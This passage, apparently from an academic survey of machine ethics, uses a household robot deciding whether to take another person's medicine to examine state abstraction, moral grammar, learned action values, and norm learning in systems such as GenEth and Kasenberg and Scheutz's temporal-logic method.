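Better sensors would not help. The robot may have known perfectly well whose bottle it was before the abstraction discarded the fact.

### What a penalty restores

A designer could subtract 5 points whenever the robot takes someone else's medicine. Taking Anna's bottle would then be worth 4, so s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> would no longer merge, and the robot would go to the cupboard.

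In a third state, s<sub>3</sub>, the bottle is Ben's but has a cracked lid. Taking it would spill the tablets, and cleaning them up would carry a 5-point penalty.

| State | Taking the bottle | Going to the cupboard | Status of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| s<sub>1</sub>: Anna's bottle | 9, or 4 with the penalty | 6 | Forbidden |
| s<sub>2</sub>: Ben's bottle | 9 | 6 | Permitted |
| s<sub>3</sub>: Ben's bottle, cracked lid | 4 | 6 | Permitted |

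With the penalty, s<sub>1</sub> has the same rewards as s<sub>3</sub>, so φ<sub>model</sub> can merge the two states. The merged state records that taking the bottle lowers the reward, but not whether the reduction comes from Anna's rights or from a mess on the floor, so the norm about ownership still cannot be stated.

The robot will also take Anna's bottle, despite the penalty, whenever doing so yields more reward than the alternative. If the cupboard is empty and the nearest shop is eight minutes away, going to the shop yields 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot takes the bottle, which yields 4. It does the same whenever the alternative takes more than six minutes. A penalty of 1,000 would prevent this, but it would also stop the robot from taking the bottle when Ben's life was in danger, unless the reward function also contained the emergency exception.

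### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that ownership makes no other difference to the robot. If Anna scolds it, or hides her bottle the next day, the rewards or transitions may differ, and s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> stay distinct without a designed penalty. But if she doesn't react, for example because she never notices that tablets are missing, the states can merge again, although her claim to the bottle hasn't changed.

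A designer can also change the test for merging, most simply by requiring that merged states agree on the deontic status of every action. This works, but someone must supply the norms before the abstraction is built. Alternatively, the robot could keep a separate score for each norm. Taking the bottle would score (9, −5) in s<sub>1</sub> and (4, 0) in s<sub>3</sub>, where the second number records breaches of the medicine norm, so the two states would not be merged. Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm is similar in that it attaches each penalty to an identifiable norm.

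An agent can also use more than one description. It could plan its errands over abstract states, then check its plans against a fuller record that includes who owns what. This takes more memory and computing time, but the agent can still apply norms about ownership.

In Soar and ACT-R, modellers usually decide what goes into working memory, and no algorithm merges states by their rewards, so the argument applies to these architectures only indirectly. A modeller who considers only what the robot needs to fetch painkillers will probably leave out the same facts.

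### Features that norms need

Comparing pairs of cases that differ in only one feature shows which facts a description must include. If people judge the two cases differently, a description that omits that feature is too coarse for the norm in question.

| Feature | One case | The other case |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | Ben shoves Anna | Anna shoves Ben |
| Cause | Ben knocks Anna's tablets into the sink | Ben is standing there when the cat does it |
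| Intention | Ben takes a bottle he knows is Anna's | He takes it thinking it is his |
| Means or side effect | A diverted trolley stops because it hits a man | It stops because it hits a boulder just behind him |
| Ownership | The robot brings Ben Anna's bottle | It brings him his own |
| Consent | Anna has said yes | Nobody has asked her |
| Role | A nurse on duty opens a patient's medicine locker | A visitor opens it |
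| Place | Someone shouts in a library | Someone shouts at a football match |
| Danger | Ben has a headache | Ben will die without the medicine |

A flat list of features cannot distinguish the two cases in the first pair, since "Ben, Anna, shoving" describes both. The description needs relations with slots for the person acting and the person affected. Ownership, consent and role are also relations, and a camera often cannot capture them. A photograph of Anna's bottle looks the same whether or not she agreed an hour ago to share it.

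Malle and colleagues also count the time of day, the type of event and who is present as part of a context. They describe two ways an agent might use these facts. It could collect enough clues to decide that it is in a library, then activate all the library norms. Or it could let single features, such as someone else's phone, activate norms directly, and rely on the right features occurring together. The second method suits the medicine norm, which applies in any room. It works less well for a norm about shouting, because one bookshelf is poor evidence that the room is a library. The two methods can also support each other, because a few already active norms narrow down where the agent is likely to be.

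The same feature of a situation can count more under one norm than under another. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to intentions and other mental states depends on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. It also varies with the relationship between the people involved, the culture, and whether the issue is harm, purity or loyalty. Some laws impose *strict liability*, under which a person can be liable without having meant any harm. The entry *Morality* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some scholars consider the relative importance of intentions and outcomes a major difference between cultures. An agent should therefore record intention separately and let each norm specify whether it matters. If the perceptual system reported only "wrongful taking", norms could not differ in how they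 treat intention.

### A grammar for moral judgment

The legal scholar John Mikhail has made the fullest proposal for how people get from a story to a verdict. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, compares moral judgment to language. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and Mikhail thinks people likewise apply moral rules that they cannot state. On his account, the mind converts a story into a structured description before any rule applies:

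1. *Time.* It identifies the events and puts them in order.
2. *Cause.* It works out which events bring about which others.
3. *Good and bad effects.* It marks a death as bad and the prevention of a death as good.
4. *Intention.* Unless the story suggests otherwise, it assumes that the agent is aiming at the good effects. Whatever the agent does to bring them about is a means, and the other results are side effects.
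5. *Type of act.* It classifies parts of the description in terms that a lawyer would recognise, such as battery or homicide.
6. *Deontic status.* It applies rules to the result.

The act trees in a presentation by Mikhail (2023) show how the two trolley cases come out:

| | Footbridge | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the man and causing the train to hit him, both of which are battery | Throwing the switch and turning the train |
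| End | Preventing the train from killing the five | The same |
| Side effects | The man's death, which is homicide | The train hitting the man, which is battery, and his death, which is homicide |

The man's death is a side effect even on the footbridge, because the plan depends on the train hitting him but would work just as well if he survived. The footbridge case differs because the battery, meaning harmful contact without consent, is a means to the plan's goal.

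Two rules then produce the verdicts. The first prohibits battery. Both cases involve battery, since the bystander at the switch knows that the train will hit the man. The second rule, the principle of double effect, lifts the prohibition if the battery is neither an end nor a means, the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and there is no better option. The switch case meets these conditions, but the footbridge case does not.

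Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, breaks battery down further. An American summary of tort law from the 1930s gives it five elements: an act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact, a lack of consent, and a lack of privilege, such as a right of self-defence. The 1965 version defines battery by the first three elements and treats consent and privilege as defences. Mikhail conjectures that some other animals might recognise the basic wrong, while only humans represent the defences. The division is also useful for an agent. The medicine norm likewise has a basic wrong (knowingly taking someone else's medicine) and two defences (the owner agreed, or there was an emergency).

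People fill in several of these elements when a description omits them. The footbridge story doesn't say that the stranger objects to being thrown in front of a train, but readers assume it. An agent that used only what the story states would have no information about the stranger's consent.

### Evidence for the grammar, and its critics

Mikhail cites evidence from psychology, linguistics, anthropology and neuroscience for an inborn moral faculty. He says that none of it is conclusive and that it supports the idea only modestly.

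Mikhail also reanalysed the 25 "personal" dilemmas from the 2001 brain-imaging study behind Greene's conflict theory. By his count, 22 describe battery or intentional homicide, two more involve rape or sexual assault, and one is a failure to rescue. The 19 "impersonal" dilemmas are more mixed. They include theft, tax evasion and environmental policy, and only one describes a purposeful battery. Greene's group had attributed the difference in brain activity to emotional and less emotional kinds of moral judgment. Mikhail replies that the two sets of dilemmas described different kinds of wrong, and that emotion may follow from recognising a battery instead of producing the verdict. He identifies a real weakness in the comparison, but the fact that a lawyer can sort the dilemmas this way does not show that the participants' minds did so.

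In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) rewrote the two trolley cases to remove most of their emotional force, and people still judged them differently. In another experiment, people distinguished breaking a moral rule from doing something wrong all things considered. An agent that reproduces human judgment therefore needs at least two outputs, one for the violation and one for the overall verdict. For example, if the robot takes Anna's medicine to save Ben's life, it might say that it broke a rule and was right to do so.

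In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz (2007) finds the evidence for an inborn morality unpersuasive. Cushman and Greene (2011) propose that people first have intuitions about particular cases and then build principles from them. These intuitions depend on general abilities to judge causes and intentions. The double-effect principle would therefore be complicated because ordinary thinking about cause and intention is complicated.

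A robot designer can set aside the question of what is inborn, because both sides agree that the description must include causes and intentions. They disagree about whether the principle produces the judgment or summarises it, and this affects how an agent should explain itself. If Cushman and Greene are right, a person who cites a principle may have worked it out after making the judgment.

Mikhail proposes that the mind identifies harmful contact and lack of consent, but his scheme does not give an agent a method for recognising them in a camera image or an ordinary sentence. His emphasis on bodily harm also leaves out many of the norms a household robot would encounter, such as those about privacy and queuing.

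### Values attached to actions

An agent could also avoid pushing people simply because pushing has turned out badly before. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that some human moral judgments work this way. He based his account on two families of learning algorithms. A *model-based* algorithm predicts what each action will lead to and chooses the action with the best outcome. A *model-free* algorithm uses past rewards to assign a value to each action in a given kind of situation, then chooses by those values without predicting outcomes.

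In the footbridge case, model-based reasoning favours pushing, because one death is better than five. But pushing people has usually led to tears and punishment, so a second system gives the action itself a negative value, and the two systems conflict. Flipping a switch has no such history, so most people accept it.

Cushman's evidence includes an experiment in which people performed pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. They knew nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion. They constricted more than when people watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that did not look harmful. The result is good evidence that people can find an action aversive without expecting a bad outcome. It is weaker evidence about how they judge trolley cases, although Cushman also reports that people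 who most disliked performing harmful actions were more likely to reject sacrificing one person for several.

The description must identify an action's target even in this account, which seems to need a much simpler description than Mikhail's. The value of swinging a hammer, for example, depends on whether the target is a nail or a shin. Distinguishing means from side effects requires a more detailed description. Cushman suggests that people also learn values for internal actions, such as choosing a subgoal. Choosing "harm a person" as a subgoal has led to bad outcomes in the past, while choosing "divert a train" has not. To use these values, the agent must already have described its plan in terms of subgoals and identified one of them as harming a person, which is much of what Mikhail's grammar does in its fourth and fifth steps.

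The learned value also depends on which situations the agent treats as the same. Suppose the robot's description contains only "bottle on the table", and Anna reacts so strongly to losing her tablets that taking her bottle earns −11 instead of 9. If one bottle in ten is hers, the average value of taking a bottle is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7. This exceeds the 6 for the cupboard, so the robot takes every bottle, including Anna's. If one in five is hers, the average is 5, and the robot will not bring Ben even his own bottle.

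Values of this kind are also slow to change after new information. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing it after eating its fill. Similarly, a robot that had learned to avoid Anna's bottle might keep avoiding it after she told everyone to help themselves. It would then fail the test of whether behaviour changes when the norm changes.

Cushman uses learned values to explain only part of morality. He thinks the aversion to incest has an inborn basis, and he accepts that people also follow rules they have put into words. His account is best read as a theory of why some actions feel wrong to people who can't give a reason.

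### Too coarse and too fine

Keeping every fact in a description ensures that no relevant one is lost, but it can make a norm too specific to apply to new cases. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible situations, so five features allow 32 and 20 allow 1,048,576. If the robot records that Anna objected when the bottle was white and the day was Tuesday, it will not apply her objection to a blue bottle on Thursday. A suitable category for her norm is roughly "medicine that belongs to someone else", which is narrower than "bottles" but broader than "the white bottle on Tuesday".

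Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same problem. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that an exact abstraction cannot simplify anything when no two situations are exactly alike. They therefore study approximate abstractions, which merge situations that are nearly the same. One common version lets the rewards for each action differ by up to a tolerance ε and sets a similar limit on differences in transition probabilities.

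This tolerance is dangerous for norms that exist only as penalties. With the 5-point penalty, taking the bottle is worth 4 in s<sub>1</sub> and 9 in s<sub>2</sub>, so a tolerance of 5 points on rewards merges the two states again. Minor norms would disappear first because their penalties are smallest. For example, a robot could keep the prohibition on taking medicine but lose the one on using Anna's favourite mug.

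Coarse descriptions help when experience is scarce. Starre and colleagues explain that merging more states gives the agent more data about each abstract state but introduces more error from treating different states alike. A robot in a new household has heard very few norms, so it has good reason to generalise broadly, but it also knows least then about which distinctions matter to the household.

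### Who chooses the features

Jong and Stone (2005) observe in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* that a human usually has to supply the abstraction. They propose an algorithm that finds irrelevant features by examining policies the agent has learned in similar tasks. Walsh and colleagues extend the idea to the other kinds of abstraction. Their procedure solves several practice tasks, applies an abstraction to each, and identifies the features the abstraction depends on. For future tasks, it keeps every feature that was relevant in at least one practice task.

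This rule is cautious, but it can still discard ownership. Suppose a robot trains in ten homes where everyone shares their medicine. Who owns a bottle never affects the rewards, so the procedure drops the owner from the description. The eleventh home is Anna's, where the robot needs to know who owns a bottle but has no place to record it. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen features may be insufficient when there are few practice tasks or the new task is unusual.

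Malle and colleagues suggest making the designer's job easier by restricting where the robot works. A nursing home or a cafeteria has few enough contexts that someone could list reliable signs of each. The designer still has to know what the people there care about, and residents may care about things that no designer thought to list.

An agent can also take the features from what people say. When a speaker states a norm, Companion's norm frames record the context that the speaker mentions, so Anna can make ownership relevant by talking about "my medicine". The community then chooses which features matter, instead of the designer, provided that the agent already has a concept of ownership and can find out who owns what. Algorithms that learn principles from examples are similarly limited, because they can select only from the features that someone has included in the cases.

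## Extracting principles from cases and applying them in new contexts

An agent that describes cases using the right features still has to learn how those features combine into a principle. It can learn this from people's verdicts on particular cases or from watching what people do. GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, learns from verdicts. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz infer norms from observed behaviour and express them as formulas in temporal logic.

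### GenEth: a rule from three verdicts

In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), an ethicist enters dilemmas one at a time, each with two possible actions. The ethicist says which action is better and names the relevant features, such as harm or respect for someone's autonomy. GenEth turns each feature into a duty to increase or reduce it. A whole number records how far each action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative). The program then subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better action's, so each case becomes a short list of differences.

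Three invented cases about medicine illustrate how it learns. They involve two duties, *respect* for Anna's say over her medicine and *care* for Ben. In the first case, taking the bottle scores −1 for respect and 1 for care, while leaving it scores 1 and −1. Leaving it is better, so the scores for taking it are subtracted from the scores for leaving it, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2 for respect and −1 − 1 = −2 for care.

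| Case | Better action | Respect | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben has a headache, and Anna has not agreed | Leave the bottle | 2 | −2 |
| Ben has a headache, and Anna has agreed | Take it | 0 | 2 |
| Ben will die without the medicine, and Anna has not agreed | Take it | −2 | 4 |

GenEth also reverses the signs in each case to make a counterexample, which represents preferring the worse action. Its rule is a set of minimum values for the differences, which start so low that the rule accepts everything. The program raises them until the rule rejects every counterexample, and if that would exclude a genuine case, it adds an alternative clause. This is a form of *inductive logic programming*, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples.

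1. After the first case, "respect ≥ −1" is enough. It accepts (2, −2) and rejects the counterexample (−2, 2).
2. The second case adds the counterexample (0, −2), which that rule would accept. The rule becomes "respect ≥ −1 and care ≥ −1, or respect ≥ 1".
3. The third case would contradict the first if the ethicist gave Ben's death the same score as his headache, because identical numbers would then have opposite verdicts. GenEth detects such contradictions, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a wider scale. Here the scale for care widens to run from −2 to 2.

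The final rule prefers one action to another if any of these holds:

- respect ≥ −1 and care ≥ −1
- respect ≥ 1 and care ≥ −3
- care ≥ 3

The second clause protects Anna's medicine when Ben has a headache, and the third is the emergency exception. A robot could cite the clause behind its choice and the case the clause came from. Anderson and Anderson consider this a major advantage over statistical methods.

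MedEthEx, an earlier system by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, needed even fewer examples relative to its task. It handled a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties, and four training cases were enough for it to learn a principle that covered the rest.

A rule can fit all its training cases and still go wrong on others. Anderson and Anderson's main example is a principle, learned from six cases, for when a car should take control from its driver. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, steering the car back is preferable under the first clause, and letting the driver swerve is preferable under the second. Because each action is preferable to the other, GenEth counts them as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge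 that six cases do not cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle.

### Five ethicists, 28 questions

Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and most of the ethicists matched it on every question. Treatment refusal caused the most disagreement.

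One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without those answers, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so the overall figure reflects both remembering and generalising. The test also compares only verdicts, and an ethicist might agree with the program for a different reason.

Anderson and Anderson proposed another kind of test in 2007, which Brown (2012) summarises. Judges see a decision by a person and one by a machine, and pick the less moral one. The machine passes if judges do not pick its decisions significantly more often than the person's. This avoids treating one group's answers as correct, though a machine could pass by being no worse than careless people. Brown also describes EthEl, a system that uses an ethical principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when to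 report a refusal to an overseer.

### Norms as formulas about time

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, start with recordings of what someone did in each situation. Their program looks for a formula in *linear temporal logic* that explains the behaviour. This logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G means "always", F "at some point", X "at the next step" and U "until". In this notation, the medicine norm could be:

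G(takesOthers → (agreed ∨ emergency))

At every moment, if the robot is taking someone else's medicine, the owner has agreed or there is an emergency.

Such formulas can also cover norms that depend on the past. For example, a robot that may give Ben one tablet a day must track whether he has already had one that day. Arnold and colleagues show that a reward based only on the current state cannot capture such norms unless the state records the relevant history.

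The program judges a formula partly by its *violation cost*, which is the number of time steps that someone would have to delete from a recording for the rest to satisfy the formula. Later steps count slightly less:

Viol<sub>φ</sub>(τ) = min<sub>N</sub> Σ<sub>t∈N</sub> γ<sup>t</sup>

Here φ is the formula, τ is the recording, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. N can be any set of steps whose removal makes the rest of the recording satisfy φ. If someone breaks the norm once, at step 10, and γ is 0.99, the cost is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.90.

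A low cost is not enough, because a formula such as "always true" fits any behaviour. The program therefore compares the m recordings with an agent that acts at random in the same surroundings:

Obj(φ) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Viol<sub>φ</sub>(τ<sub>i</sub>) − m × Viol<sub>φ</sub>(random)

Lower scores are better. The comparison lets the program learn from the housemates' restraint, since a random agent would often take Anna's bottle and they do not. If Anna keeps the bottle locked away, even a random agent would rarely take it, so the housemates' restraint is little evidence of a norm. The score still cannot distinguish a norm from a shared dislike of the tablets.

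The second measure is length, because shorter formulas are easier to understand and less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The program keeps a population of 100 formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters them. It returns those that no other formula beats on both fit and length, and the designer chooses among them.

### What the program recovered

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the program in two small simulated worlds. The first has a good state and a bad state. The demonstrator always tries to reach the good state, but each attempt has only a 1% chance of success. When the program used only what happened, the correct formula, "always good", was among the best in 2 of 20 runs. In most runs, the only best formula was one that nothing could satisfy. When the program used the demonstrator's actions and their likely results, it found the correct formula in all 20 runs. The experiment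 shows why a learner has to consider what people are trying to do as well as the outcome.

In the second world, a cleaning robot followed the rule "always keep vacuuming until the room is clean", but had to stop to recharge. The program never returned that rule among its best answers. It found "the room is always clean" and "the room is always clean again at some point" in all 20 runs. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the first may describe the behaviour better than the original rule, because it is simpler and leads to the same actions.

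That is true in the training world, but the two rules could lead to different actions elsewhere. If a person offered to clean the room, a robot following the original rule would keep vacuuming, while one whose goal was a clean room could accept the help. The demonstrations included no such case, so they could not show which rule the robot was following.

The search was also slow. The version that considered actions took about nine hours, though this world had only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a future learner could set the demonstrator new problems. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) explores learning such formulas by asking questions. In Anna's house, a useful question would be what people do in an emergency.

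### When inferred norms conflict

An agent with several formulas may be unable to satisfy them all. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) handle this with the penalty-minimising algorithm mentioned earlier. Each norm has a weight, and every step for which the agent suspends the norm adds that weight to the penalty, or slightly less for later steps.

A simulated cleaning robot has weights of 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injuries. When it finds a puddle that could damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, because waiting carries a penalty of 2.97 and vacuuming the puddle would carry one of 200. When it finds broken glass and cannot warn anyone, it vacuums the glass despite the damage to itself, because leaving the glass for even one step would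 carry a penalty of at least 5,001.

In another scenario, the robot can warn a person who is on the phone. The likely interruption carries a penalty of 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a total of 103.96, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass. This choice depends on the discount factor as well as the norms. With a factor of 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200, which would make vacuuming it the option with the lower penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

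The designer set those weights by hand. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer them from behaviour by finding weights under which the best plan resembles what the demonstrator did. They tested this in a grid of nine squares with one good square and one bad one, using four pairs of weights. The candidate norms also included two false ones: staying in the bad square and avoiding the good one.

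In three of the four tests, the learner reproduced the demonstrator's choices exactly, although the weights it inferred were only roughly right. For example, it inferred 0.67 and 0.33 when both true weights were 0.5. In the fourth, the demonstrator gave so much weight to avoiding the bad square that it ignored the good one, and the learner gave some weight to a false norm of avoiding the good square. Kasenberg and Scheutz attribute the error to a setting in their algorithm. The mistake is also understandable because ignoring something can look much like believing it is forbidden.

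This method needs a list of candidate norms to start with, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. It also copies whatever the demonstrator does. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shopper who can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the shopper, and the penalty for being caught is 100. Stealing has the higher expected value whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%, so a program that learned from such shoppers would learn to steal.

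### Four variants of the medicine case

Both methods can learn from the three medicine cases used above. GenEth receives the verdicts, and the formula learner watches a housemate carry out the better action each time. Suppose the formula learner finds two candidates:

- Short: G(takesOthers → agreed)
- Full: G(takesOthers → (agreed ∨ emergency))

The short formula has four symbols and the full one has six, but the full one fits better if housemates take medicine in emergencies more often than a random agent would. In that case, the designer has to choose between brevity and fit.

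| New case | Right action | GenEth's rule | Short formula | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's inhaler is in the car. Ben is slightly wheezy, and nobody has asked her. | Leave it | Leave it | Forbids taking it | Forbids taking it |
| The bottle on the table is Ben's own. | Take it | Take it | Allows taking it | Allows taking it |
| A visitor will die without Clara's adrenaline pen, and she is out. | Take it | Take it | Forbids taking it | Allows taking it |
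| Anna agreed on Monday but changed her mind on Tuesday. Ben has a headache. | Leave it | Depends on the scores | Depends on "agreed" | Depends on "agreed" |

GenEth's correct answers depend on someone scoring the new cases properly. The input to its rule is only how much taking the object would violate respect, not the words "inhaler" or "car". The formulas likewise need a program or person to label the inhaler as medicine that belongs to someone else. In the last case, both methods allow the robot to take Anna's bottle if "agreed" means that she once said yes, but neither allows it if "agreed" means that she agrees now.

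The methods respond differently when a feature is missing. Suppose the cases don't record who owns the bottle. If an ethicist says that Ben may take his own bottle but not Anna's, GenEth receives two identical cases with opposite verdicts and reports a contradiction. The formula learner would count the times people take medicine without agreement as occasional violations, and it might learn a weaker norm without any sign that a feature was missing.

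GenEth recommends bringing Ben his own bottle because its rule includes care for him. The formulas only permit it, so a robot using them would need a separate goal of helping Ben.

### What a fair test of transfer needs

A fair test has to change the surface of a case separately from its moral structure. Replacing Anna's painkillers with a hiker's water-purifying tablets changes only the surface, so a system that has learned the principle should give the same answer. A different answer suggests that the system depends on familiar words. Adding a sentence saying that Anna has agreed barely changes the surface, but it should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the system has probably ignored a relevant detail.

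The test should count a pair of cases as correct only if the system gets both right, because a program that always leaves medicine alone would otherwise score 50% on pairs with opposite answers. People who did not build the system should write the cases and supply the expected answers. The system should receive an ordinary description of each case, including irrelevant details. If a researcher has marked consent and danger in advance, changing the surface details tests very little, because mechanisms such as Soar's chunking already replace particular objects with variables.

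Several systems have passed part of such a test:

- GenEth learned that a car should take over when a bale of hay lies ahead, the driver is braking and another vehicle is close behind. A test question left out the vehicle, which changes the structure but little of the surface, and most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth's answer. People had identified the ethical features.
- MoralDM followed an Iranian story when only its surface changed and rejected the analogy when its structure changed. Blass and Forbus's generalisations also distinguished dilemmas that were nearly alike but had opposite answers. Both programs worked from formal descriptions.
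- Kasenberg and Scheutz's weight learner chose correctly in a square where it had never seen the demonstrator act. They expect explicit norms to carry over to new worlds that share the same basic propositions, but this experiment stayed in one world.

None of these results shows that a system can find the morally relevant features in an ordinary account and then apply a principle it has learned.

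### Language models as suppliers of features and norms

Researchers have used language models to write rules for Soar and have proposed using them to provide Clarion's intuition. A language model could also read an account of an event and fill in the features that GenEth or a temporal formula needs, or suggest norms for the weight learner. The symbolic part would then apply the norms consistently and record the reasons for its actions. This works only if the language model identifies the morally relevant features of each case.

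*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on this and related skills. For each of 12 published moral scenarios, the models had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Ordinary people also answered the scenarios, and another 590 people compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model.

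No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills. GPT-4o did best overall and was significantly better than the human answers on four. Its advantage at identifying features means it would beat a human answer about 58% of the time. The human answers were better than average because the researchers had picked the best of four to six for each scenario.

Kilov and colleagues point out that the models may have seen these scenarios in training, and that the scenarios contained few irrelevant facts. So they wrote 12 new ones in which the relevant features were hidden among irrelevant details. Several models then did significantly *worse* than people at identifying what mattered. A household robot faces conditions more like those in the second experiment, because Anna's kitchen also contains irrelevant objects. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer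 ones may do better.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment. It tested eight models on cases with added irrelevant material. The additions affected the number of features the models listed much more than the subject matter of those features. This is good evidence that the subject matter stays stable when irrelevant details change. But a model that always overlooked ownership would also be stable, so a test also has to check that the list changes when a relevant fact does.

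Another objection is that good answers may come from imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*, in which a model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more problems that Haas and colleagues raise: moral judgment is hard to test because it depends on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints.

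A symbolic architecture could reduce the last problem by storing one set of norms and using the language model only to describe situations, but the wording of the prompt would still matter. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested 12 open models on four sets of moral problems and found that prompts based on values and ethical theories made their judgments more consistent. The quality of the prompt mattered more than the size of the model. Whoever writes the prompt may therefore be supplying part of the principle.

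An error in the description is also harder to notice once it has become a fact in the robot's memory. If the model's description wrongly includes Anna's consent, the norm will permit the robot to take her bottle, and the robot's explanation will sound convincing. A designer could require the model to output "yes", "no" or "unknown" for ownership, consent and danger, and to quote the evidence for each answer. The robot could then ask Anna about any "unknown". A fixed list of questions would still miss features nobody had thought of, such as whether these were her last two tablets.
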